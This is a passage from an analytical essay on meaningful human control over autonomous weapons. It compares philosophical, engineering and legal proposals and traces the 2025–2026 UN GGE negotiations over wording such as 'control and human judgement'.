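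They are right about her responsibility, but this makes the tracking condition too easy to satisfy. A munition that attacks every truck on a road would track the reasons of a commander who did not care who was in the trucks. If a more scrupulous commander took over, the munition would stop tracking the commander's reasons, even though its software and the traffic had not changed. Armed forces could then improve their control over a weapon by appointing a commander with lower standards, which would be odd.

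Veluwenkamp's proposed solution distinguishes motivating reasons from normative ones. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, such as a belief or a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. For example, a commander may believe that a truck carries soldiers when it carries families. Her belief motivates her to attack, but the families' presence is a normative reason to hold fire.

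Veluwenkamp reads MHC as requiring a weapon to track normative reasons, and argues that this follows from the theory's origins. An addict's behaviour responds very well to her cravings, yet accounts like Fischer and Ravizza's imply that she lacks control, because she cannot act on her good reasons to stop. On this reading, a weapon that reliably carries out mistaken or criminal intentions is similarly not under MHC, because it does not respond to the good reasons against carrying them out.

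Another difficulty arises if tracking is also supposed to identify who is responsible. The presence of families in the truck gives the commander, the designer and the operator the same reason to stop the attack. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, all reasons are shared in this way, so no set of reasons belongs to one person. Veluwenkamp therefore prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to determine whether the weapon responds to the right reasons and facts.

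This division of labour works better than the original theory. The commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon is fully responsible for the attack, but because the weapon fails on tracking, she cannot defend herself by citing how well she controlled it. It also means tracking alone shows little about human control. A machine could respond to every relevant reason even if nobody understood it, so whether the control is human would depend almost entirely on tracing.

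The weakness of tracing is that no single person may understand enough about the whole system. One team builds the sensors, another trains the software and a third plans the missions. Machine learning makes the tracing condition even harder to meet.

The condition cannot sensibly require one person to know everything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recognise that a pilot has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Likewise, a commander may not need to know how the image recognition works, as long as they know when it fails. This knowledge is close to the competence Wood requires.

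It is better to keep requiring that one person have the necessary understanding. Relaxing the condition further, so that a group's combined understanding counts, would suit Umbrello's view of the military as a single agent, but the people behind the tanker strike together understood enough to prevent it, and it still happened. An army could give one officer the job of reading the test annexes, asking which civilian vehicles are due on the road, and refusing the launch if the answers conflict. If no officer could learn enough to do this for a particular weapon, that would be a good reason not to use it.

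### Engineering versions

Tracking and tracing define what a system should achieve but not how to build it. In *Meaningful human control* (2021), Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, including van den Hoven, proposed four properties that designers can work towards. They illustrated these with self-driving cars and hiring software, but the properties also apply fairly easily to weapons.

1. **The system has an explicit moral operational design domain.** Car makers already specify the roads and conditions in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues would add the situations in which a system ought to operate, since a hammer can injure someone but ought not to. A munition may be able to search for trucks over a town, but its domain could exclude towns.
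2. **People and software have compatible representations.** If an operator's map shows a school and the munition's software recognises only "military truck" and "other", nothing in the software corresponds to the operator's concern.
3. **A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority.** An officer with two seconds to decide lacks the ability to judge a target. One who sees that an attack should stop, but needs a general's permission to stop it, lacks the authority.
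4. **Explicit links connect the software's actions to people who know they are responsible.** For each strike, a record might show who chose the target profile and who approved the launch. Those people would also have to have known at the time that they would answer for the result.

An inspector could use this list of properties to check a munition before anyone launches it, and report if the manufacturer has no written domain for it. But the properties do not determine how much ability an officer needs before it is fair to hold her responsible. Writing a moral domain also reopens the question of whose reasons count, because somebody has to decide what the weapon ought to do.

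*Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the bow-tie diagram that safety engineers use to analyse accidents. In the original diagram, the dangerous event is in the middle, the events that led to it fan out on the left, and the consequences and attempts to limit them fan out on the right. The adapted version puts people working with machines in the middle and surrounds them with larger and larger layers, from groups of connected systems to organisations, societies and the whole planet.

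For the tanker strike, the middle would be the moment when the munition matches the tanker to its target profile. The test annex, the choice of munition and the order to launch would go on the left. An alert to other units, an inquiry and a change to the software would go on the right. An analyst could then look for missing connections, such as the one between the annex and the commander.

Flemisch and colleagues also distinguish direct from indirect control. Direct control uses real-time feedback and can pass through many layers. During the raid on Osama bin Laden, for instance, officials in the White House Situation Room had a live connection to the site, and the president could have aborted the mission. Officials exercise indirect control in advance, for example by writing rules of engagement. Commanders teach these rules to soldiers or engineers build them into software, and people apply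 them much later.

Indirect control weakens as time passes and situations grow more complicated. Flemisch and colleagues expect that most people would eventually stop calling it effective or meaningful. This usefully corrects McFarland's claim that autonomous control is human control. Control exercised through software written earlier may be real at first and fade later, even though the software stays the same. Flemisch and colleagues' model does not show when this happens, and they describe the diagram as a rough mind map. Anyone who wants a time limit for a munition therefore has to estimate the risk separately.

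Flemisch and colleagues hold that people have meaningful human control, and can be accountable for a situation, only if they have enough ability, authority and autonomy to control it. Otherwise they may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". An operator close to a machine can take the blame for a failure she could not have prevented, much as the front of a car crumples to protect its passengers. The officer in case C is at some risk of this because her name is on every approval.

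### Control or command

Devitt's phrase "meaningful human command" replaces "control" with a term armies already use. A commander has the authority to give orders and is responsible for how subordinates carry them out, without supervising them constantly or approving each shot. If command is the right model, humans can still be responsible for a munition with no radio link, since soldiers also lose contact with headquarters. The commander would set out the mission beforehand in an advance control directive.

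This helps with tracing because it makes one identifiable person responsible for learning what the weapon can do, and makes it harder for that person to later blame the programmers. A directive that listed the weapon's known faults might have alerted the commander to the problem with tankers.

Command over an autonomous weapon does much less for tracking. Command over soldiers works partly because soldiers understand what their commander is trying to achieve. A soldier ordered to attack trucks on a road can see that a truck is full of children, hold fire and report back, and can refuse a plainly unlawful order. A munition with fixed software can do only what its designers and users provided for. Commanding it therefore means choosing its settings, which was already the subject of the debate about control.

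If families drive towards a munition that nobody can recall, it will attack unless the commander's directive happens to cover the situation. Human command may still be formally complete, because the commander signed a careful directive and accepts responsibility. Replacing the word "control" with "command" therefore clarifies who must answer for the deaths, but doesn't give anyone a way to prevent them.

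Governments could also find it easier to accept "command" than "control" without changing anything, because every army already has commanders. To change more than the name, the standard would have to specify what a commander must know about a weapon and the circumstances in which no commander may launch it.

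## Proposed conditions for meaningful human control

Since 2013, campaigners, lawyers and researchers have tried to specify what a commander must know about an autonomous weapon and when no commander may launch it. Most of their proposals call for well-understood weapons and informed users. They disagree mainly about whether a person must still be able to intervene once the weapon is searching for targets. The answer largely determines whether a munition without a radio link is acceptable.

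### Informed people and tested weapons

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) summarises three requirements that Article 36 set in its first paper on meaningful human control, in 2013. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for treating an object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

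Roff and Moyes expanded this list for Article 36 in 2016. They start from the premises that hardly anyone would accept a machine that uses force with no human control at all, and that pressing "fire" at a computer's prompt, without understanding why, is not enough. Their version has four elements:

1. Predictable, reliable and transparent technology. Without it, users cannot foresee what the weapon will do. Since every tool eventually breaks, designers should also make it fail gradually instead of catastrophically.
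2. Accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. A weapon turns someone's intention into a result in a particular place, so the user has to understand all three.
3. Timely human action and a potential for timely intervention. A person must start the weapon while the information behind that decision is still relevant.
4. Accountability to a certain standard. People who expect to face consequences have a reason to take care beforehand.

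Under the third element, Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene where a weapon works faster than people can, and they say that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. A rule that shuts a munition down when it counts too many vehicles might therefore qualify, even if nobody is watching. But the rule could not authorise a second attack, because they require a new human judgement for each attack.

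Roff and Moyes do not say how predictable a weapon must be or how accurate the information must be. They regard these as political choices, so two governments could endorse all four elements and still disagree about most weapons.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control asked for much more in 2014. It wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change since they planned the attack, enough time to deliberate about the target, and a means of rapidly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre, writing for an American think tank, replied that people have fought without perfect awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and without a way to abort an attack since they first threw rocks at each other. They argued that a definition of control cannot show what is new about autonomy if hardly any weapon has ever met it.

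Horowitz and Scharre worked from existing practice instead. They looked at soldiers storming a building, pilots firing at aircraft they cannot see, ships launching missiles, and the supervised defensive systems that at least 30 countries owned. They took it that people control all of these weapons and asked what the cases have in common. They found three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
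2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and instructors have trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

The first two components are meant to keep people legally accountable and morally responsible. The third deals with a weapon that is lawful when it works but might attack many wrong targets when it fails.

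The ship's gun in case A was bound to pass under this method, because guns like it were among the examples. The conclusion may still be right, but the three components are not independent evidence for it. The rock is also a poor precedent for a munition that flies for hours. In practice the second component is the hardest to meet, since someone who sends a munition to find and attack trucks near a town usually does not know enough to ensure the strike will be lawful.

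### Controls on the weapon, the surroundings and the people

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC ran a joint project on the same problem. In its report, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, look for measures that reduce the unpredictability of an AWS or compensate for it, and sort them into three kinds:

- Controls on the weapon's parameters of use, such as the type of target, the area, the duration, the force of the explosion and a way to deactivate the weapon.
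- Controls on the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it is active.
- Controls through human-machine interaction, which let a person supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary.

A user needs enough of each to be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects in the environment where it is used, and to exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in every attack. Boulanin and colleagues insist that decisions by designers and planners cannot replace measures at the point of use.

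They also doubt that a narrow target profile alone is enough. They worry particularly about profiles that fit vehicles both enemy soldiers and civilians use, unless the user can reliably keep all such civilian vehicles out of the area. This is nearly a judgment on the trucks in case B.

Boulanin and colleagues expect human supervision to remain necessary, but a single supervisor is not enough for them. They cite a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

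people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

Murphy and Burke's formula requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload (equipment the vehicle carries, such as a camera), and one safety officer. One munition with one camera would need three people, and 30 of them would need 61. The formula is probably best treated as a rule of thumb, because 30 identical munitions over an empty stretch of sea would hardly need 61 people, and Murphy and Burke found that too many operators make coordination worse.

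In May 2021 the ICRC called for new binding rules, citing the loss of human control and judgement in the use of force. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the ICRC wants states to prohibit AWS that target people and AWS that are unpredictable by design. It would allow the rest under tight constraints, including a requirement that a person be able to supervise the weapon and veto its attacks.

A ban on weapons that target people answers the objection from dignity more directly than any test of the user's knowledge, because the ban applies even if the weapon never makes a mistake. But it would probably not cover a munition whose target profile describes trucks, even though the munition would kill anyone inside a truck it hit.

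### Rules that assign a level of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive their conditions from the three roles they reserve for people: guarding against malfunctions (the "fail-safe actor"), bearing criminal responsibility (the "accountability attractor") and making the decisions about people's lives (the "moral agency enactor").

Their argument for the first role is that machines and people make different mistakes. Researchers have made machine-learning software mistake school buses for ostriches, an error no soldier would make. A weapon could therefore have a better overall record than soldiers and still make errors that a person would catch at a glance.

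For the second role, Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. To rely on this test, the commander has to be confident that the battlefield still resembles the picture they had when they gave the order. Even a munition that targets only radars can fail this condition, because the enemy may move a mobile radar next to a school. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject simply making states pay for any civilian harm, regardless of fault, because compensation repairs damage but does not condemn a crime as a conviction does.

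The rules based on these roles use Sharkey's five levels of human control, with slight changes. A person selects the target at level 1, chooses from a program's suggestions at level 2, approves the program's choice at level 3, and can only override it at level 4. At level 5, nobody takes part after the weapon is activated.

An if-then "bridge rule" assigns one of these levels to a weapon in a given use. The "if" part covers three kinds of property. "What" properties describe the mission: whether it is defensive, whether planners already know the target, and whether it involves people. "Where" properties describe the surroundings, especially whether civilians are present and how quickly conditions change. "How" properties describe the weapon's abilities. Loitering, learning and swarming all count as reasons for more human control.

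For example, level 4 is sufficient if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are orderly enough. The gun in case A would meet both conditions on the open sea. It would fail the second near a busy airport, so the crew could not leave it in automatic mode there.

Where no rule applies, the default is level 1 or 2. States can depart from it only by international agreement, and Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest what they might agree to:

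- Level 4 only for weapons that defend against objects.
- Level 3 for targets that planners have already chosen, with an operator confirming that nothing relevant has changed.
- Level 3 for attacks on people, or on vehicles and buildings with people inside, in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. Someone can then check whether the people are wounded or surrendering.
- Level 5 never, unless the limits on time and space are so tight that each choice of target still traces back to a person.

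In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini accepted level 4 for all purely defensive weapons. They later restricted it to defence against objects, which seems wise after the Patriot incidents, because a system that fires at aircraft may kill their crews.

Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish between two uses of missiles. In the first, someone fires a salvo at a particular row of enemy tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same tank. This is level 1, because the person picked out those tanks. In the second, Britain's Brimstone missile searches a "kill box" that an operator has drawn on a map. Nobody has chosen the target, and Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception for this use. They add that an early Brimstone, which could only work this way, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force therefore had it modified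 so that people could mark the target with a laser.

The strict default has an odd consequence for case C. An officer who approves each recommended strike is at level 3, so the arrangement would need an exception although it is not an AWS. An officer who picks from a list is at level 2 and needs no exception, even though an officer who always picks the first item does no more than approve it. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly address this by requiring software that presents information understandably and explains its suggestions, along with training in where the software goes wrong.

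### Kwik's five elements

Jonathan Kwik, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, looked for common ground instead of starting from principles. For *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), he collected statements by governments, organisations and scholars from 2013 to 2021 and gave each the same weight. He found five elements, which follow the order in which a commander plans an attack:

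1. Awareness, which is technical (understanding the weapon), contextual (understanding the place) and about interaction (how the weapon will respond to that place and to the enemy's countermeasures).
2. Weaponeering, which here means deciding whether to use this weapon at all.
3. Context control, which consists of system control over the weapon's settings, operational control over the area, time and surroundings, and linked control through a live connection.
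4. Prediction.
5. Accountability.

Kwik's main addition is to link the elements. Prediction depends on awareness and context control. Accountability depends on all the earlier steps, since a commander who knew what the weapon might do and chose to use it anyway cannot easily plead ignorance. An assessment after the attack adds to awareness for the next one.

Because the elements are linked, a commander can make up for weakness in one by strengthening another. A commander who does not understand a munition's software well might sensibly confine it to one hour over an empty desert. Over a road, though, the commander has to know something about the software's faults to choose the right restriction, such as keeping the munition away from water tankers.

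Kwik calls the decision whether to use a weapon the ultimate form of human control. Refusing to launch is the surest precaution, but a commander can refuse to launch any weapon, including one that nobody could aim. Having this choice therefore does not show that the weapon would be under control once launched.

Kwik's method also has trouble where his sources contradict each other. Some say a live connection is essential for MHC, and others deny it. This is the most important question for a munition without a radio link, but Kwik includes linked control with a warning that opinions differ and leaves the question to later work.

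### Command responsibility as a model

Matthew Miller, in *Command Responsibility* (2021), defines meaningful human control as the control that responsible command requires. Miller, a US Army lawyer, points out that commanders do not pull every trigger. The law makes them answerable for their forces because they control the operation as a whole, and it can hold them criminally liable if they should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to act. An AWS must therefore allow commanders to do three things that they already have to do with soldiers:

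1. Understand what the weapon can and cannot do, and pass this on to their forces.
2. Limit at least the time and the space in which it operates.
3. Investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

The third condition is rare among these proposals and may be hard to meet. A loitering munition destroys itself and any records on board when it strikes. Without a live data link, investigators might have a copy of the software but not the sensor readings it responded to.

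Roff and Moyes note that command responsibility applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime and the commander had effective control over that person. A munition cannot commit a crime, so if it killed refugees, prosecutors would have to rely on what the commander did. Miller replies that commanders' duties to train their forces and investigate possible violations would still provide accountability. The model seems more convincing as a set of design requirements than as a basis for criminal convictions.

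### The two cases under each proposal

The table applies the proposals to the ship's gun on the open sea and to a loitering munition that does not require approval for its targets. A dagger (†) marks a verdict that follows from a proposal's conditions but is not stated in the proposal itself.

| Proposal | Case A: ship's gun | Case B: loitering munition | Condition that decides |
|---|---|---|---|
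| International Committee for Robot Arms Control | Excluded† | Excluded† | Time to deliberate about each target |
| Roff and Moyes | Permitted with limits† | Permitted with limits†: one attack per launch | A new human judgement for each attack |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Permitted | Permitted with limits† | Enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Permitted with limits† | Permitted with limits†: trucks only where no civilian trucks can enter | Reasonable certainty about the effects |
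| The ICRC's call of 2021 | Permitted with limits† | Permitted with limits† against objects; excluded against people | The type of target, then a person's power to veto |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Permitted with limits: level 4, by international agreement | Excluded† | No level 5, and level 4 only for defence |
| *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* | Permitted with limits† | Permitted with limits†, or excluded without a link if linked control is compulsory | Linked control, which Kwik leaves open |
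| Matthew Miller | Permitted with limits† | Permitted with limits† | Limits on time and space, and the ability to investigate |

Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise Israel's Harpy at length and rule out level 5, but they do not formally declare the Harpy unacceptable. Their verdict on case B therefore has to be inferred, though they come close to stating it.

In the third column, the limits behind "Permitted with limits" are very different. Matthew Miller's conditions might allow a nine-hour search of a marked area if the munition kept good records, but Roff and Moyes would probably treat the search as several attacks in one flight and forbid it. Horowitz and Scharre think trained operators can control weapons that nobody can recall, so they could accept a munition without a radio link. The ICRC could not, because nobody could veto the munition's strikes.

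### What a predefined task can satisfy

The conditions also differ in what they act on: the goal r, the decision rule π, the environment or the live commands u.

| Condition | What it acts on | Can a predefined task meet it without live supervision? |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target type, area and duration | Goal | Yes |
| Predictable, reliable and tested software | Decision rule | Yes, for the conditions that testers covered |
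| Automatic shutdown | Decision rule | Yes, for situations that someone foresaw |
| Keeping civilians out | Environment | Yes, while the exclusion holds |
| Accurate information for the user | Goal, through the person who sets it | At launch, but the information ages |
| A new judgement for each attack | Goal, which a person must renew | Only if the task is a single attack |
| Supervision and veto | Live commands | No |
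| Choice or approval of each target | Live commands | No |
| Accountability and investigation | The next mission's goal and decision rule | Yes, if records survive |

McFarland and others who regard software as a form of human control could therefore accept most of the conditions on most of these lists. They disagree with stricter writers mainly about the two conditions that require live commands and how long a single human judgement remains valid.

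A cordon keeps civilians out only if guards maintain it, so an army that uses one may have replaced live supervision of the munition with live supervision of the road. This could work well, but the guards must be able to stop any civilians who drive past them, because nobody can stop a munition that has no communications link.

### One standard or several

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that no single level of control suits every weapon. They think the Dutch government's "wider loop" approach, which places control at the planning stage, may work for targets that planners already know about and can map, but not for those that a munition comes across. At the other extreme, a ban on all autonomy would remove guns that protect crews from missiles, though hardly anyone objects to them. Requiring supervision everywhere would suit those guns, but armies could then build attacking weapons that act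 too fast for a supervisor to do anything useful.

Others also want control to vary with circumstances. Merel Ekelhof's ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapons* (2018) warns that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore how armed forces operate. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) rejects a yes-or-no view of control, since control can also depend on how competent the available people and machines are.

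A single standard can still require different things in different settings. Boulanin and colleagues ask every user for reasonable certainty, which takes far more work to reach over a town than at sea. Amoroso and Tamburrini differ from them mostly on who decides what a situation requires, and when. Road law uses both approaches. A duty to drive at a safe speed leaves the judgement to the driver, while a posted limit settles it in advance. The posted limit will sometimes be too strict, but it doesn't depend on the judgement of a driver who may be in a hurry.

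An army that wants to launch a weapon is a poor judge of its own certainty, and outsiders rarely see its reasons, which favours if-then rules for weapons. If states had agreed on a list of exceptions, other governments could at least ask whether a weapon was on it. Amoroso and Tamburrini also propose that states notify one another of any exception they want and give legal and ethical reasons for it.

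Rules that one government sets for itself are less dependable than internationally agreed ones. Amoroso and Tamburrini praise a US directive that sets different levels of control for different weapons, but senior officials can waive it. Even internationally agreed rules need interpreting. An army might call a munition defensive because it destroys radars that could guide missiles, or call a valley empty without having checked for shepherds. Deciding which rule applies would give commanders back some of the judgement that the rules were meant to take away.

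The choice of default matters most for weapons that negotiators have not thought of. Suppose a state builds small ground robots that hunt uncrewed supply vehicles. Under the rules the ICRC calls for, the state could probably use them if they were predictable and someone could veto their attacks. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, a person would have to choose each target until the state persuaded others to agree to an exception.

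That is a reasonable place to put the burden, because the people at risk from a new weapon seldom have a say in its use. But if every exception needed consensus, one government could block the exception for guns like the one in case A, and no navy would leave its ships undefended while it waited for agreement. A treaty could avoid this by including the exception for such guns in its text and keeping the strict default for weapons developed later.

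## What states have written and what they dispute

No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, so governments have not had to argue about which guns a treaty should exempt. States have written national policies and years of negotiating drafts, and in September 2026 the parties to the CCW adopted a non-binding report by consensus. Nearly all states accept that people must keep some kind of control over these weapons. They disagree about whether a person who sets a weapon's task in advance has already exercised that control.

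### Judgement without control, and control without judgement

The best-known national policy is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires every weapon's design to let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. *Human Responsibility Retained*, a May 2026 analysis from the Lieber Institute, a law centre at West Point, still treated the directive as the foundation of US policy.

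The United States explains its preference for "judgment" with the example of an operator who reflexively approves every strike a weapon recommends. The weapon cannot fire without her approval, so she has control, but she exercises hardly any judgement. The officer in case C could easily end up doing the same. Conversely, a commander who studies a valley for a day and then launches a munition with no radio link has exercised a lot of judgement but has no control after the launch. The US example therefore shows that approving each strike is not enough, but it does not show that judgement alone would be.

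The United States holds that the "appropriate" level of human judgment varies with the weapon, the mission and even the function within a weapon. The Lieber Institute gives the example of a defence against drones, which may need less live human input than a loitering munition in a city. This approach is sensible, but the directive lets the department decide what is appropriate for its own weapons, so outsiders have no fixed standard to hold it to. In the same analysis, the institute warns that oversight under a flexible standard can become nominal when the workload is heavy. It cites reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender proposed, though Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reporting on that system.

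In March 2026 the US delegation to the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Pakistan's delegate gave what is probably the best answer in September. He distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine transcript. A commander could take every possible care and still launch a weapon that nobody can stop.

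### The draft of December 2025

Diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft as of 18 December, listed elements for an instrument that might or might not be binding. Under its central provision, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure that the use and effects of AWS complied with international law. States "should" ensure this through measures that included the following:

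- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects
- a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in the field
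- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" a mechanism by which it destroys or deactivates itself
- a defined perimeter, and a restriction to "military objects".

None of these measures requires anyone to watch the weapon. Because of the "and/or", a munition could have a self-destruct timer instead of a radio link.

The last measure might have mattered most in case B. The ICRC read it as limiting AWS targets to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships. On that reading, a munition could have targeted radars but not civilian trucks that an army had requisitioned. Negotiators had removed the restriction by July 2026, and the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for it to be restored.

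In 2025 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether people can exercise control before a system selects a target. Human Rights Watch (2025) replied that limits work less well the further ahead people set them, and that people should exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before". It gave the example of proportionality, which someone has to judge in surroundings that change quickly.

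Article 36, the organisation that introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", was less absolute. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, it told the group that such phrases are shorthand and get their substance from specific rules on the context of use and on understanding the weapon. This seems the more useful answer to the chair, because a limit set beforehand could be set ten minutes or ten hours before a strike.

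### The last week of talks

When the GGE met for its final session on 31 August 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgement". Israel, which makes loitering munitions, welcomed the change. Its delegate said the original phrase, read as one concept, could suggest ongoing human control over the weapon. In practice, he said, people might exercise judgement through a system's design, its operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate it. By then, Israel's negotiating position was more or less McFarland's argument that autonomous control is human control.

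Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgement" and "control". Pakistan explained that the word order matters because, if only the judgement is expressly human, control might be something that a machine exercises over itself. An engineer would find that reading natural, since a controller can be software. To rule out this reading, the chair's text added that human beings exercise such control "directly or indirectly".

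This addition caused its own dispute. Sri Lanka called the word "indirect" a loophole that would reduce human control to programming before a mission. Canada thought indirect control was legitimate and that people could take the necessary steps before or during an attack. The ICRC, which wants new law to require supervision, said that existing law requires humans to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

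Delegates then argued about what people must be able to do after launch. Under the chair's text, humans could exercise control indirectly "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with IHL. Pakistan objected that a state could fulfil its whole duty by making this determination in good faith, whatever the weapon did afterwards. Norway said that a determination before activation is sometimes enough, but that the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

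Ireland wanted people to remain able to put their judgement into effect "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this contradicts the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return for its human user, and that an autonomous weapon system could still abort the attack after that point. The system could do so, however, only for reasons that someone had foreseen.

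Norway offered a narrower reading of the Irish idea, in which people must be able to apply the result of a legally required judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires it. This was probably the best proposal of the week, because the crew in case A could comply even though they cannot make a fresh judgement in the few seconds before the gun fires, and it would still constrain someone who sends a munition out for nine hours.

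The United States acknowledged the worry about long gaps between a human judgement and its effects. It proposed measures for redirecting or calling off an attack, or for monitoring the weapon and intervening, but only "to the extent feasible". The proposal would demand much more if feasibility covered the choice of weapon as well as what people can do after launch. The United States also held that three measures are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps that limit harm to civilians. It asked for stronger wording on the last measure than the chair had proposed, arguing that being able to limit a weapon's effects isn't enough if people don't do it.

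Israel, Canada and Australia saw the chair's list of measures as examples states could choose from. Egypt and the ICRC wanted all of them to be compulsory, and the ICRC pointed out that the list already let states decide how large an area or how long a period to allow. China called human control the core of the provision but asked to delete the limits on duration and area.

Belgium found a gap in the clause that let a weapon substantially change its mission if "a human" approved. The wording would have allowed an employee of the manufacturer to approve the change, so Belgium asked that the human be someone operating the system.

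### What the report kept and lost

The delegates stopped the clock on Friday 4 September and adopted their report after midnight. The chair presented it the following week at a meeting to prepare for the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference. Human Rights Watch had already complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. According to a machine transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria said, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental.

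The table compares the December draft with the adopted report as the chair, several governments and Human Rights Watch described it.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Report of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement", which people exercise directly or indirectly |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict, according to the chair; IHL only, according to Human Rights Watch |
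| Ethics | Due regard for ethical considerations | No reference |
| Design and development | States must take the prohibitions and measures into account in both | No reference |
| Legal review of new weapons | States "should" conduct it | States "must" conduct it |
| Review of modified weapons | States should review significant changes | Missing, according to France |
| A weapon that changes its own mission parameters | Not significantly, without human intervention | Limits missing, according to France |
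| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Human Rights Watch lists the four qualities in the last row among the things that the final version "removes". It is right about the final round of changes, but the wording had already disappeared once before. The July draft required all four qualities, as the ICRC's working paper shows, but the December draft did not include them. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that participants complained in January that previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing.

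The chair described a remaining requirement that people be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects. This requirement covers part of predictability but much less of explainability. Traceability matters mainly after the weapon has been used, when investigators want to know what the sensors recorded and who set the target profile.

Panama regretted that the report left out ethical considerations, which supports Human Rights Watch on that point. The campaigners seem to overstate the loss on the applicable law. The United States had suggested the phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict" during the session, and Norway understood it to include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war.

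One change, by contrast, strengthened the wording. Participants had complained in January that the draft treated legal reviews as mere recommendations, and the word "must" was later added to the paragraph on reviews. Türkiye mentioned this in a statement on the last afternoon, recorded in a United Nations transcript, but insisted that "must" only reflects obligations each state already has.

Türkiye also put on record that the references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. Türkiye's understanding does not bind other governments, but China, Norway and Pakistan had all supported saying that constant direct control was unnecessary. Norway and Pakistan also wanted people to be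 able to act on a later judgement, an ability Türkiye did not mention.

### Whether a pre-programmed strike would pass

Suppose a commander sends a munition with no radio link to search an empty valley for military radars. The munition destroys itself after an hour. She has good information about the valley and has concluded that any strike there would be lawful.

| Wording | Would the strike pass? |
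|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch: control at the time of attack | No, unless the munition strikes very soon after launch |
| Directive 3000.09: appropriate levels of judgement | Yes, if the department considers judgement at launch appropriate |
| The December draft | Yes, because it has limits and destroys itself |
| The chair's September text: "provided they determine" | Yes, because the commander has made the determination |
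| Ireland's proposal: capacity throughout the operation | Probably not, as Singapore and Finland read it |
| Norway's reading of that proposal | Yes, unless circumstances change so that the law requires a new judgement |
| Israel's proposal: control on condition that the use complies with IHL | Yes, if the strike is lawful |
| The adopted report | Very probably, as indirect control |

If the commander sent the same munition after trucks near a town, and its sensors could not tell soldiers from refugees, almost every wording would rule out the attack, but most would do so because IHL already forbids it. This is explicit in Israel's version, under which people would have control whenever the use was lawful, so "control" would add nothing to the law. Only the demands of Human Rights Watch and Ireland, and Norway's if circumstances change, would require a person to be able to intervene after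 launch.

### The November conference

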